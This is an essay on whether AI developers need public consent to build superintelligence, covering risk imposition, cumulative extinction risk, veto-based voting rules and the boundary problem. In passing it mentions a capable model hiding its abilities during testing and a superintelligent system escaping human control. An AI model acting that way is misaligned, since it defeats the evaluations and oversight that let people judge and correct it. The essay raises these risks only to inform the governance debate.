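If governments and companies can still slow, redirect or refuse advanced AI, they are choosing for everyone else when they go ahead with it. Some people think the public should have agreed first because the technology is dangerous. Others would object to a few companies remaking everyone's work and institutions even if the technology were safe. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong separates these two objections in the debate about cooling the planet. Anyone who exposes people to serious harm owes them a moral justification. A decision that changes the background conditions of everyone's life also has to be legitimate, meaning that whoever makes it needs the right to decide for everyone else.

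### The taxi and the bridge

Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) gives the example of a passenger in a taxi with her two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver asks whether they should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. She declines, as nearly anyone would.

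Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5 when Häggström was writing. The passenger knew the odds, whereas nobody had a reliable estimate of the chance that a new AI model would take control from humans. The driver also asked first, and he would have risked four lives rather than eight billion. Häggström thinks these differences give Altman an even stronger duty of restraint. However, a useful AI model is worth far more than five minutes, so his argument depends on the possible loss having grown more than the possible gain.

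Humanity survived Altman's release of GPT-5, but that doesn't settle whether he was entitled to release it. A driver who jumps his car over a gap and lands safely has still gambled with his passengers' lives. Häggström compares this to the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and judged this very unlikely, but in their report, dated 1946, they still called further work "highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people who ordered the test did not, and they asked nobody outside the project.

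But people impose small risks on one another all the time. Van drivers overtake cyclists without asking permission, and Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to worry about. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested that a risk may be acceptable without the exposed person's permission if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A cyclist, for example, gets parcels from vans and occasionally endangers pedestrians herself. AI fits this description badly. Most people would share in any medical advances, but they can't expose AI developers to a comparable risk in return, and the developers' owners stand to gain far more than everyone else.

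### What two per cent adds up to

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, estimated in *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023) how much danger he would accept in return for advanced AI. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of an existential catastrophe that they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

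Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the extinction risk that a person would accept from continued AI development, but doesn't reveal his own figure. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, though he is reluctant to rely much on this calculation because decision theorists disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. A 2% chance, which is not tiny, amounts to 160 million deaths on average.

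Häggström warns against applying the figure to one release at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, and for each new version of Claude and Gemini. If each release carries a risk r, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n releases is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each release has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 18% over ten releases and about 51% over 35. To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, the risk per release could be no more than about one in 1,700.

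The risks are probably not independent. If there is a 2% chance that the whole way of building these models is fatal and a 98% chance that it is harmless, 35 releases carry the same 2% risk as one, and each release that people survive is some evidence that the next will be harmless too. On the other hand, developers make each generation more capable, so later releases may be much more dangerous than earlier ones. The 51% is therefore an illustration rather than a forecast, but it still shows that someone could agree to each release separately and end up facing a total risk that she would have refused at the start. Anyone who wants consent to AI's dangers has to ask about the development path as a whole.

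People would also need to know what they were accepting. A surgeon can tell a patient how often an operation has gone wrong, but superintelligence has no such record. Häggström notes that in 2023 Dario Amodei put the risk of disaster between 10% and 25%. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and that their current tests can't do this, partly because a capable model may hide its abilities during testing. Uncertainty does not rule out consent altogether, since volunteers in the first human trial of a drug agree to risks that nobody can measure, but they have been told that the risks are unknown and can refuse to take part.

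### When everyone has a veto

Aaronson was speaking only for himself, and his neighbour might accept a risk of one in a million, or no risk at all. The taxi driver had only three passengers to ask. In *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, Asveld (2006) names scale as one of the most prominent differences between medicine and other technology, since a doctor typically treats one patient at a time.

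Hansson explained in 2006 that almost every large engineering project would be impossible if everyone it affected could veto it. Without that veto, some people will face risks they refused. Hansson thinks the procedure shouldn't then be called informed consent, because individuals have no right to opt out.

Unanimous consent quickly becomes unlikely as a group grows. If each person is 99.9% likely to agree, independently of the others, there is about a 37% chance that 1,000 people all agree. With 10,000 people, the chance is about one in 22,000. Giving everyone a veto also gives people a reason to hold out. The last landowner on the route of a railway can demand most of its profit in exchange for her consent, even if she has no objection to the railway.

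Hansson also objected that informed consent invites people to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they might have wanted to help develop the alternatives. This objection may matter more for AI. A patient usually needs only to accept or refuse, because the surgeon knows which operations are possible. But a citizen who can only accept or reject a finished AI model has had no say in whether its developers should have built a tool for nurses instead. Hansson thought informed consent could still apply in business between a company and particular people, such as its customers and employees.

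The philosopher Jukka Varelius replied in 2009 that a group can use informed consent without giving every member a veto, and that where a veto is inappropriate, a person's power over the decision should depend on how much she has at stake. For example, a town might consider a reservoir that would destroy ten homes and give 1,000 other households slightly cheaper water. A simple vote would approve it by 1,000 to 10. If losing a home counts for 200 and cheaper water for 1, the reservoir loses by 2,000 to 1,000. Varelius also allows for compensation. If the town's offer of good new houses reduces the ten families' loss to 50 each, the reservoir wins by 1,000 to 500.

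Giving more weight to people with more at stake works well for AI's effects on work, where a translator may lose her career and a shareholder may gain a little money. It helps less with extinction, because everyone's life is at stake, so everyone gets roughly the same weight, and nobody would be left to compensate. Somebody also has to set the weights, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about those too.

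### Weaker kinds of consent

Wong instead asks whether people can consent without saying so. Explicit consent, his term for people actually agreeing in advance, faces Hansson's problem and others. People who are not yet born cannot be asked, and nobody can leave the planet to avoid a change in its climate.

An official might instead infer consent from how people behave in similar situations. Someone who drives to work seems to accept some chance of dying for convenience, so perhaps she would accept an equal chance from a new technology. Wong doubts this inference, which assumes that experts can measure the two risks on one scale and that people apply the same values in both situations. It also lets experts decide for everybody while they claim to follow the public's wishes. And the driver can stop driving if she no longer accepts the risk, but she can't opt out of the risk from a superintelligent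 system that someone else has built.

Another possibility is hypothetical consent, or what people would agree to under suitable conditions, for example if they were fully rational and the procedure were fair. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A person who would have sold her house at a good price, had anyone offered, still owns it. Hypothetical consent may show that a policy is reasonable, but then the justification comes entirely from the reasons for the policy. Wong adds that technologies that reshape human life raise questions about what a good life is, and reasonable people will disagree about the answers.

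Wong thinks people's preferences among these kinds of consent follow from their views of democracy. Someone who wants citizens to take part directly will tend to demand explicit consent, while someone who trusts elected representatives may be satisfied if people would accept the institution that decides. Wong does not say which kind of consent is best.

Some refusals may also deserve less respect than others. *Earned Consent* (Pacaol and Tumulak, 2026) argues that the world may override a refusal of solar geoengineering when those refusing are primary contributors to the emissions that made it necessary. This limit on consent is plausible for climate but hardly transfers to AI, because people who refuse superintelligence did not cause cancer, even if their refusal delays a cure.

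Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent is a poor fit for decisions about a whole society. He still thinks AI companies need democratic consent, and in 2025 he said this would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters understood the risk. *Full speed ahead!* (2026) sets a more definite standard. Häggström writes there that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a prohibition, but that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

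John Locke faced a similar difficulty in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He held that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can acquire political power over them without their consent. But he also saw that a community that needed everyone's agreement could hardly ever act. He argued that people each consent once, to form a community, and in doing so agree to accept its majority's decisions. Humanity has never formed such a community, so on Locke's theory it isn't clear why a majority of the world could consent for the minority.

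A majority vote would still be much better than a decision by a few companies, because it treats each person's life as equally important. But a majority vote can't justify everything. If 60% of people voted for a gamble that might kill everyone, the other 40% could reasonably say that the majority had no right to gamble with their lives. They could not move away or reverse the decision at the next election, as people who lose an ordinary vote often can. That is a good reason to require more than a bare majority before anyone takes an irreversible risk, although the drawbacks of refusing the risk make it a weaker one.

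### The people who would die waiting

The taxi story changes if one of the relatives is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the canal. The five minutes may save his life, so the others could now harm him by refusing.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill about 170,000 people a day, and a superintelligent system that did what people wanted might cure nearly all diseases and reverse ageing.

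His simplest model compares building it now with never building it. He assumes that the average person now has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence works, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, like that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Average remaining life would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

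(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Developers could also wait and make the technology safer. In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay is usually a few years at most, but it is longer when the initial danger is very high and safety research is slow. Under many assumptions, he favors moving quickly until developers have the capability, then pausing briefly before using it fully.

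Much of this disagreement is about how far a delay would reduce the risk of extinction, as a rough calculation shows. About 62 million people, or 0.8% of the world's population, die each year. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points to prevent more deaths among people now alive than it caused. Someone who expects a year of research to cut the risk from 20% to 15% should therefore want to wait, while someone who expects it to fall from 1% to 0.9% should not. Anyone who also cares about future generations has a stronger reason to wait, but Bostrom deliberately leaves them out of this paper.

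These figures can't replace consent. The heart patient in Bostrom's own comparison decides for herself whether to have the operation. A surgeon may not operate on a whole ward without asking, even if the average patient would live longer. Häggström adds that people want other things besides more years. He thinks most people would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% chance of AI killing everyone in 2030. He cites no survey to support this, but overruling such a person for her own good is paternalistic.

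Medicine already accepts slower progress for the sake of consent. The Nuremberg Code, a set of research rules written after Nazi doctors experimented on prisoners, calls a subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Informed Consent*). Researchers might find some cures sooner if they could experiment on unwilling people, but patients who die waiting for those cures have no right to demand such experiments.

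Even so, those patients have a real complaint against a ban on AI. Stopping someone from throwing a rope to a drowning man is worse than failing to throw one yourself. A government that forbids AI research is similarly stopping others from trying to help the patients, who never agreed to the ban. Aaronson makes a similar complaint about the opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, who felt sure they were saving the world but, in his view, left it burning more fossil fuels.

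Requiring everyone's consent would rule out a ban on advanced AI as well as its development, because no available course has the agreement of everyone whose life depends on it. The requirement therefore can't settle which course to take. Governments could reduce the conflict by allowing AI built for medical research while holding back systems meant to surpass people at everything. Patients waiting for cures would lose less from this than from a complete halt, but they would still lose something if general systems turned out to be much better at finding cures.

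### Power over other people's lives

Lazar and Pascal think that developers would need the public's permission to build artificial general intelligence even if they solved the safety problem, because the technology would transform economies, politics and culture. In a democracy, citizens are supposed to govern together as equals, so a few people at a few companies should not make such a choice alone.

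This applies the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Wong notes that the Oxford Principles, an influential set of proposals for governing geoengineering, appeal to the same idea. A say is much less than a veto, so the principle avoids Hansson's problem. However, it gives too many people a say in too many things. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice will greatly affect all four men, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries.

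Business decisions raise the same objection. A new supermarket may ruin a grocer, but the grocer has no right to forbid it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who lose out in fair competition have no moral claim to be spared the loss, and that society should step in only against such methods as fraud or force. On this view, a translator who loses her work to AI deserves sympathy, and perhaps help from the state, but she has no more right to a say in what OpenAI builds than the grocer has in where supermarkets open.

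This reply is strong if AI resembles earlier competition. The grocer can find another job, and her vote and her taxes matter as much as they did before. If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, there would be few other jobs to find. Workers would also lose the power to strike, and governments would depend less on taxing their wages. That would change how much power ordinary people have, which is a public question even if every contract involved is voluntary. The case for asking the public is therefore stronger the more one believes the companies' own predictions. A sceptic who expects AI to be about as disruptive as the spreadsheet can reasonably side with Mill.

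Lazar and Pascal are more worried about government itself. If AI is better than most people at every mental task, it will probably be better at making and enforcing rules too. A school might let it write the timetable, then the rules on admissions, and an overworked ministry might eventually ask it which problems deserve attention first. Each step could be sensible, but people would end up letting AI choose their society's priorities without ever having decided to. Lazar and Pascal don't think an off switch is enough, since experience with automation suggests that people who supervise a reliable machine stop using the controls they have.

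This is a forecast, and a legislature could still refuse any of these steps. But it is hard to refuse a system that works better than the officials it replaces. Small approvals can also add up, as the 2% risks did, to something nobody would have approved at the start.

Another argument applies even if AI causes no harm. Philip Pettit and other philosophers in the republican tradition hold that a person is unfree when somebody else can interfere in her life at will, even if he never does, so a slave with a kind owner is still unfree. Truthdig makes a harsher version of this argument when it calls AI companies' conduct "a form of tyranny". That is an exaggeration at present, because OpenAI can't tax or imprison anyone. It would be less of an exaggeration if a single company controlled a system on which hospitals, armies and governments all depended.

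### Inventors who never asked

When people ask what gave OpenAI the right to release its models, Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power, cars or the Internet, all of which changed society enormously. He also asks what right anyone would have to take AI away now from people who want to use it. He points out that restricting a technology usually takes government force, as in the war on drugs, with its surveillance and prisons.

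The journalist Sigal Samuel answered in 2024 that inventors' past habit of not consulting the public doesn't make it right. Before the printing press and the telegraph, an inventor could hardly have consulted millions of people. More importantly, those inventions did not threaten to wipe out humanity. Governments have at least tried to put the few technologies that do under public control, through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention.

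The treaties Samuel cites support the argument less than they seem to, because governments negotiated them after scientists had built the weapons in secret. The public had a say, through diplomats, only once the danger existed. But this hardly helps the objection, because few people would defend that secrecy as a model for AI.

A better reason why most inventors don't have to ask is that the law generally lets people try things and makes them pay if they injure someone. A toaster company doesn't need the public's permission because it may have to compensate anyone whose kitchen burns down. This protects people's freedom to invent and gives companies a reason to be careful. It stops working when the possible damage is greater than the company could pay, and if humanity went extinct, there would be no courts or claimants. Nobody would tell a fertiliser company's neighbours to wait and sue if,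 as in Truthdig's hypothetical example, its chief executive thought a new product might explode and kill everyone in North America.

The freedom to innovate is therefore a good defence of most AI products, including most of those on sale now. Aaronson is right that people who want to ban these products should have to justify the ban. But the freedom to innovate is a much weaker defence of systems that their own builders think might kill everyone, because liberty has not normally included a right to gamble with other people's lives.

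### Whether use or silence counts as consent

Some people say the public has already agreed to AI by using it. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and nobody forced them to sign up.

Locke used a similar argument to explain why people must obey governments they never joined. He thought that anyone who enjoys a country's benefits, even just by travelling on its roads, tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on his wages can't really choose to leave. Hume compared this to saying that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule because he doesn't jump into the sea.

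Samuel's reply about chatbots resembles Hume's. She argues that much of the public doesn't know the real downsides of these systems, such as their energy use, and that many people adopt technology they dislike because they fear falling behind at work. She uses the social network X mainly because her profession expects it. Ignorance of important facts does undermine consent. The point about pressure is less convincing, because people also take jobs under pressure to pay the rent, and we usually say they agreed to.

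Her strongest reply is that people who use one AI system haven't endorsed the project of building a far more powerful one. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes a similar problem with personal data. An actor might agree to let a company copy his voice for audiobooks, and the resulting model could later produce a political endorsement in his voice, which he never agreed to. Similarly, a mother who asks a chatbot for a shopping list has agreed only to receive the list. Her payment may help fund superintelligence, but paying for a product doesn't mean approving of what the company does with the profits.

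Even customers who understood and supported those plans could consent only for themselves, and people who have never used a chatbot would face the same danger and the same changes to their work. The popularity of these products is better evidence of whether people would miss them if a government banned them than of public consent.

A more serious version of the argument is that elected governments could have stopped AI companies and did not, so they have consented on everyone's behalf. Representatives get general authority from an election, and they may reasonably decide not to intervene in something.

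But silence counts as consent only in some circumstances. In an example from the philosopher A. John Simmons, a chairman tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks if anyone objects. Silence is consent here because everybody has heard the question, can object easily, and knows when the chance to object has passed. A legislature that debates a limit on superintelligence and votes it down has done something similar, but one that never considers a limit has not. Lazar and Pascal describe the result as a choice that people are making passively, by default.

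An explicit decision by one country would still exclude most people. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. If Congress voted to permit superintelligence, Americans who disagreed could vote against their representatives, but Kenyans would face the same risk without a vote in US elections. Wong cites a proposal by the climate researchers David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer that decisions on geoengineering should be made by legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. No such institution now decides what AI companies may build.

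## How one public decision could be made from many people's answers

Even an institution that represented everyone AI affects, and asked them what they wanted, would have to turn their answers into one decision. Suppose 40% want companies to build AI at full speed, 35% want a pause and 25% want a permanent ban. If the option with the most support wins, companies build at full speed. But if the people who want a ban would rather have a pause than full speed, then in a vote between those two options, the pause wins by 60% to 40%. People's answers are the same in both cases, so the result depends on the rule for combining them.

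Whoever organises the vote also has to decide who can take part, which options to offer, when to ask, and whether people can later withdraw their consent. Each of these choices can favour one side before anyone has voted.

### A rule that protects minorities

In a 2026 model by Dong and colleagues, voters rate the options and also mark which ones they accept. The researchers give three reasons why a society should withhold consent from an option.

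A society should not consent to an option if too few people accept it. It might require half of voters to accept an option, or 90% if the matter is serious. It should also not consent if the option would do disproportionate harm to a minority. A vote count can't show this, because 30 people who mildly dislike an option for unrelated reasons count the same as a group of 30 who all think it the worst on the list. Nor should a society consent if a clearly better option is available, such as one that everybody accepts.

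To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981. Their rule, the "disapproval veto core", lets a united group block the options it likes least, in proportion to its size. Roughly, 30% of the voters can block what falls in the bottom 30% of their list. In symbols, a bloc S can block an option c if no member of S accepts c and

μ(B_S(c)) > 1 − |S| ÷ n

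Here n is the number of voters and |S| is the number in the bloc. B_S(c) is the set of options that every member of the bloc prefers to c, and μ is that set's share of the whole list.

Suppose 100 voters rank four options: full speed, licensed development, a pause until developers have shown that AI is safe, and a permanent ban. If everyone in a bloc ranks the same option last, they all prefer three of the four options to it, a share of 0.75. A bloc of 30 can block that option, because 0.75 is more than 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. A bloc of 25 can't, because 0.75 is not more than 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, but a bloc of 26 can. A bloc of 52 that agrees on the two worst options can block both, because its members all prefer half the list to either of them, and 0.5 is more than 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. A voter who would accept an option, even reluctantly, can't help block it.

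Now suppose that 100 voters each accept at least three of the four options. Thirty accept everything except full speed, which they rank last. Another 25 accept everything except a permanent ban, which they rank last. The remaining 45 accept all four.

| Option | Voters who accept it | Do at least half accept it? | Does it survive the veto rule? | Is it free of clearly better rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
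| Full speed | 70 | Yes | No | No |
| Licensed development | 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pause until safety is shown | 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent ban | 75 | Yes | Yes | No |

A simple majority rule would pass all four options. The veto rule removes full speed, even though 70 people accept it. The ban survives because its opponents are one voter short of a veto, but a ban that 25 people reject is hard to justify when everyone accepts both licensed development and the pause. Some other body, such as a parliament, would then choose between those two.

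A harder case is a divided country in which 52 voters accept only the pause and the ban, while the other 48 accept only full speed and licensed development. The 48 rank the pause third and the ban last. The 52 block both kinds of development, and the 48 can block the ban but not the pause, so only the pause remains. The 52 get an option they accept, and the 48 avoid the ban, which they fear most.

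A serious flaw of the veto rule is that an option can survive even if nobody accepts it. If all 100 voters disliked everything on the list but disliked the pause least, no bloc could block the pause. Dong and colleagues therefore prefer a version that compares the size of a bloc with the number of people who accept the option, not with the whole electorate. Under this version, at least half the voters must accept an option. It also gives minorities somewhat more power. In the easy-going electorate, the 25 opponents of a ban could block it, because they are a third as numerous as the 75 who accept it, and a bloc more than a quarter as numerous can veto the worst of four options.

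In the divided country, however, this version blocks all four options, including the pause. Dong and colleagues intend this to be possible, but some policy will still be in force. The same votes lead to something close to full speed if companies may carry on until the public agrees on something else, and to a pause if companies have to stop until the public agrees. The model doesn't settle which default should apply, and for AI that may matter more than the choice between the two versions of the rule.

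### What the rule does with real answers

Dong and colleagues tried several rules on five datasets. In one, people ranked four AI-written answers to each of 319 ethical prompts and could mark answers as unacceptable. The other four came from nine surveys about real elections, a survey on who should get a donated kidney, a study of how self-driving cars should behave in moral dilemmas, and 600 computer-generated electorates.

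In all nine elections, the basic veto rule passed at least one candidate whom most voters rejected, and in the median election only 4% of voters accepted the least popular candidate it passed. A majority rule passed an option that a united minority should have been able to block in 50 of the 319 sets of AI answers and in 37 of 60 trials with the kidney data. The version that Dong and colleagues prefer made neither mistake in any trial. They had already proved that it couldn't, so the tests are more useful as evidence that the other rules' flaws occur often in practice.

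The third reason for withholding consent mattered too. For 175 of the AI prompts, there was at least one answer that everybody accepted. Yet each rule that didn't check for clearly better options also passed, in at least 132 of those cases, an answer that somebody had rejected.

None of the data concerns whether to build advanced AI, and the model leaves out several things that would matter to that decision. It assumes that voters are honest. In the easy-going electorate, one of the 45 could give opponents of a ban the vote they lack by pretending that she couldn't accept a ban. The veto rule also measures harm by where people rank an option, so 26 people who mildly dislike an option can block it, while ten people who would lose their livelihoods can't.

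The person who writes the list of options also has a lot of power, so Sidley's worry about what to put on the ballot paper extends to who writes it. With only two options, a bloc needs more than half the voters to block either one, so minorities have no protection. With five options, a bloc of 21 can block the one it likes least. An official who wanted full speed to survive could list it in four slightly different versions, making seven options. The 30 voters who oppose full speed could then block at most two of the four versions.

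### Who gets a vote

So far there have been 100 voters, with no explanation of why those 100 were included. Political theorists call the question of whom to include the boundary problem. A group can't settle it simply by voting, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote on it. Frederick Whelan, quoted in Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, concluded in 1983 that democratic theory can't resolve disputes about boundaries.

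A very old answer is that everyone affected should decide. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, traces this idea back at least to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". Modern supporters of the all-affected principle ask only that those affected have a say, not the veto that the maxim implies.

A rival answer, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to everyone who must obey a decision. The two answers lead to very different results for AI. If the United States permits superintelligence, it orders no one in Kenya to do anything, so on this view Kenyans need not have a vote, although the result might kill them. If an international treaty bans superintelligence everywhere, Kenyans have to obey the ban, so they should have a vote on it. The principle would therefore require the world's permission to ban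 a dangerous technology but not to build it, which seems strange.

*Who Should Decide* (2024) argues that neither principle can work as a general rule. A university appointment affects the candidates most, yet no one thinks they should vote on it. The university's staff choose because that arrangement is likely to serve teaching and research, and the best arrangement may differ from one department to another. On this account, other values, such as equality, peace and respect for people's rights, justify democracy itself, and those values should determine who decides in each case.

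This argument is persuasive, but it doesn't give AI companies or their governments a right to decide alone. A university can leave candidates out of its decision because they can apply elsewhere and lose nothing they were entitled to, whereas people abroad have no other planet to move to. If equality and survival are the values at stake, they favour giving a very large number of people a say in whether anyone builds superintelligence, even if they don't require a single worldwide ballot.

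It also helps to ask what the decision covers. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, says that anyone who draws the boundaries of a democracy has to consider together where its decisions apply, who belongs to the deciding group and which issues that group may decide. Danish voters can reasonably decide by themselves whether AI may mark exams in Danish schools, but it is much harder to defend letting them decide alone whether to build a system that could end human life in every other country.

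In practice, two governments might decide for everybody. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, with other powerful states perhaps joining later. The practical argument for this is that these two countries lead AI development and a small council can change the rules quickly. But together they have about a fifth of the world's people, and most of that fifth can't vote their government out. The council would protect other countries from a dangerous race but give them little say over when the race could resume.

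People who don't exist yet can't vote. Arrhenius mentions in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* that proxies might represent future generations, and some philosophers have suggested reserving seats for them in parliament. Tännsjö objects that future people could never hold these representatives to account. He also argues that large political decisions affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries everyone alive will be someone who wouldn't have been born had the decision gone differently. Someone living badly in 2400 because of a choice made today can't say that another choice would have been better for her, because she wouldn't have existed under that choice. Tännsjö concludes that we don't affect such people in the ordinary sense, so the all-affected principle doesn't require us to include them.

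He still thinks it would be wrong to dispose of nuclear waste in a way that ruined later lives, but that the reason must come from morality in general and not from any particular person's complaint. Present voters would therefore have to ask what is right for the future as well as what they want for themselves. The puzzle is less pressing for AI than for nuclear waste, because the danger may come within years. Most of the people who would face it are already alive, including more than two billion children who can't vote either.

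### When to ask

The British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma about timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early twentieth-century British commission on motor cars, which thought the cars' worst problem was the dust they raised from the roads.

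Both halves of the dilemma appear in arguments about superintelligence. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, took part in a debate in November 2025, published as Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He argued that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating, and have to build and test at least large parts of it. On this view, people who vote before then would have to guess whether it is safe.

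*An International Agreement* presents the case against waiting. Nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop a dangerous capability. Once developers have trained such a system, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. Better algorithms also cut the computing power needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. If the public voted for a ban then, governments would have far more places to monitor.

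A single early vote would be simple, and companies would know what they were allowed to do. It could also cover the whole development path, so that people didn't approve a series of small risks that added up to one they would have refused. But voters would have to judge systems that nobody had seen, and those who changed their minds might not be able to vote again.

The alternative is to ask the public again at each level of capability. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) leaves open which decisions should be democratic, but suggests one candidate, the safety thresholds that developers must meet before releasing increasingly capable models. For example, a country might hold one vote before companies build AI that can do most AI research, and another before they build AI that surpasses people at everything. Voters would know more each time, but they would also be under more pressure, because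 by the second vote, hospitals and employers might depend on systems that the first vote had allowed.

Renewing consent only matters if people can still refuse. A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. If a superintelligent system escaped human control, a vote to withdraw consent would come too late. So the public would have to vote before developers trained each new kind of system, and development would have to stop unless voters agreed to continue. An early vote could establish that arrangement and an overall limit on risk, leaving later voters to judge each level with better evidence. Collingridge's dilemma would remain, but people could address it over several votes instead of all at once.

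### What would count as public buy-in

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people signed it, including the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Prince Harry and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon.

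The two conditions fit two purposes of voting that Tännsjö distinguishes, which are to add up what people want and to find a correct answer. Large groups can be very good at finding a correct answer. If each of 101 voters is 60% likely to be right, independently of the others, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each is only 40% likely to be right, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Whether a system is controllable has a correct answer that most people are badly placed to judge, so it makes sense to leave that question to scientists, but they have no special authority on whether people should want the system at all.

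The statement doesn't specify how to measure buy-in or who would judge whether it was strong enough. Buy-in could mean a favourable opinion poll in the United States, a vote in Congress, or referendums in most countries. Häggström's standard, a solid majority of the world's population, would be far more demanding than any of these.

The result also depends on how large a majority is required. Three in ten Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. If those people never changed their minds, supporters of superintelligence could still win a two-thirds majority, but not a three-quarters majority.

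Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, as saying, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Aguirre added that the institute had asked, and that people found it unacceptable. But the institute polled Americans, and although a poll is a reasonable way to learn what people think, it can't easily settle what everyone else has agreed to.

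Some supporters also describe the statement as if it had only one condition. Stuart Russell, another AI scientist who signed it, called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, argued in his debate with Ball for something like the US Food and Drug Administration, with independent experts who would weigh a system's harms and benefits before approving it. Either would leave the public out. Under the statement as written, the ban would continue if every scientist thought superintelligence safe but most people still didn't want it. *An International Agreement* describes what such a ban could look like in practice, but its suggested conditions for lifting the ban are mostly about alignment research and protection against misuse, and they don't include a public vote.

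Most critics attacked the ban or the safety test. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* collected many of their arguments and the replies. Ball thought research could hardly proceed under a rule of "until proven safe", and said he would have kept quiet if the statement had just said never. He expected any real ban to hand the remaining research to a single approved group, perhaps a cartel of governments, which might itself be dangerous. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Tegmark replied that people had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are much easier to carry out.

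Ball had a stronger argument about definitions. A law against superintelligence has to define it, and the institute has used two definitions. Its statement refers to AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's announcement uses "most". Ball worried that a ban would cover a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and was better than anyone at law and programming, even though it might be harmless. Tegmark replied that a law could list the harms that developers must rule out, without defining superintelligence. That might work for the safety condition, but voters would still need to know what they were agreeing to.

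Ball's argument about democratic politics is more relevant to buy-in. He predicted that once a regulator could block AI, people whose businesses or jobs it threatened would use that power to stop useful changes. A rule meant to prevent extinction might end up being used to prevent job losses. This is a real danger, as industries already lobby against their competitors. But people may have good reasons to refuse an economy in which nobody needs their work. Ball would have to show why they should have no say in that, as well as why they might misuse the power to block AI.

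One of Mowshowitz's readers objected to the buy-in condition, asking whether any technology from fire to mobile phones had ever met such criteria. The reader suspected it was an excuse to hold back AI more or less forever. But the residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, approved recombinant DNA research within months, after hearing from scientists on both sides, so people can approve something that frightens them. They might not approve superintelligence, but the condition would be pointless if they could never refuse.

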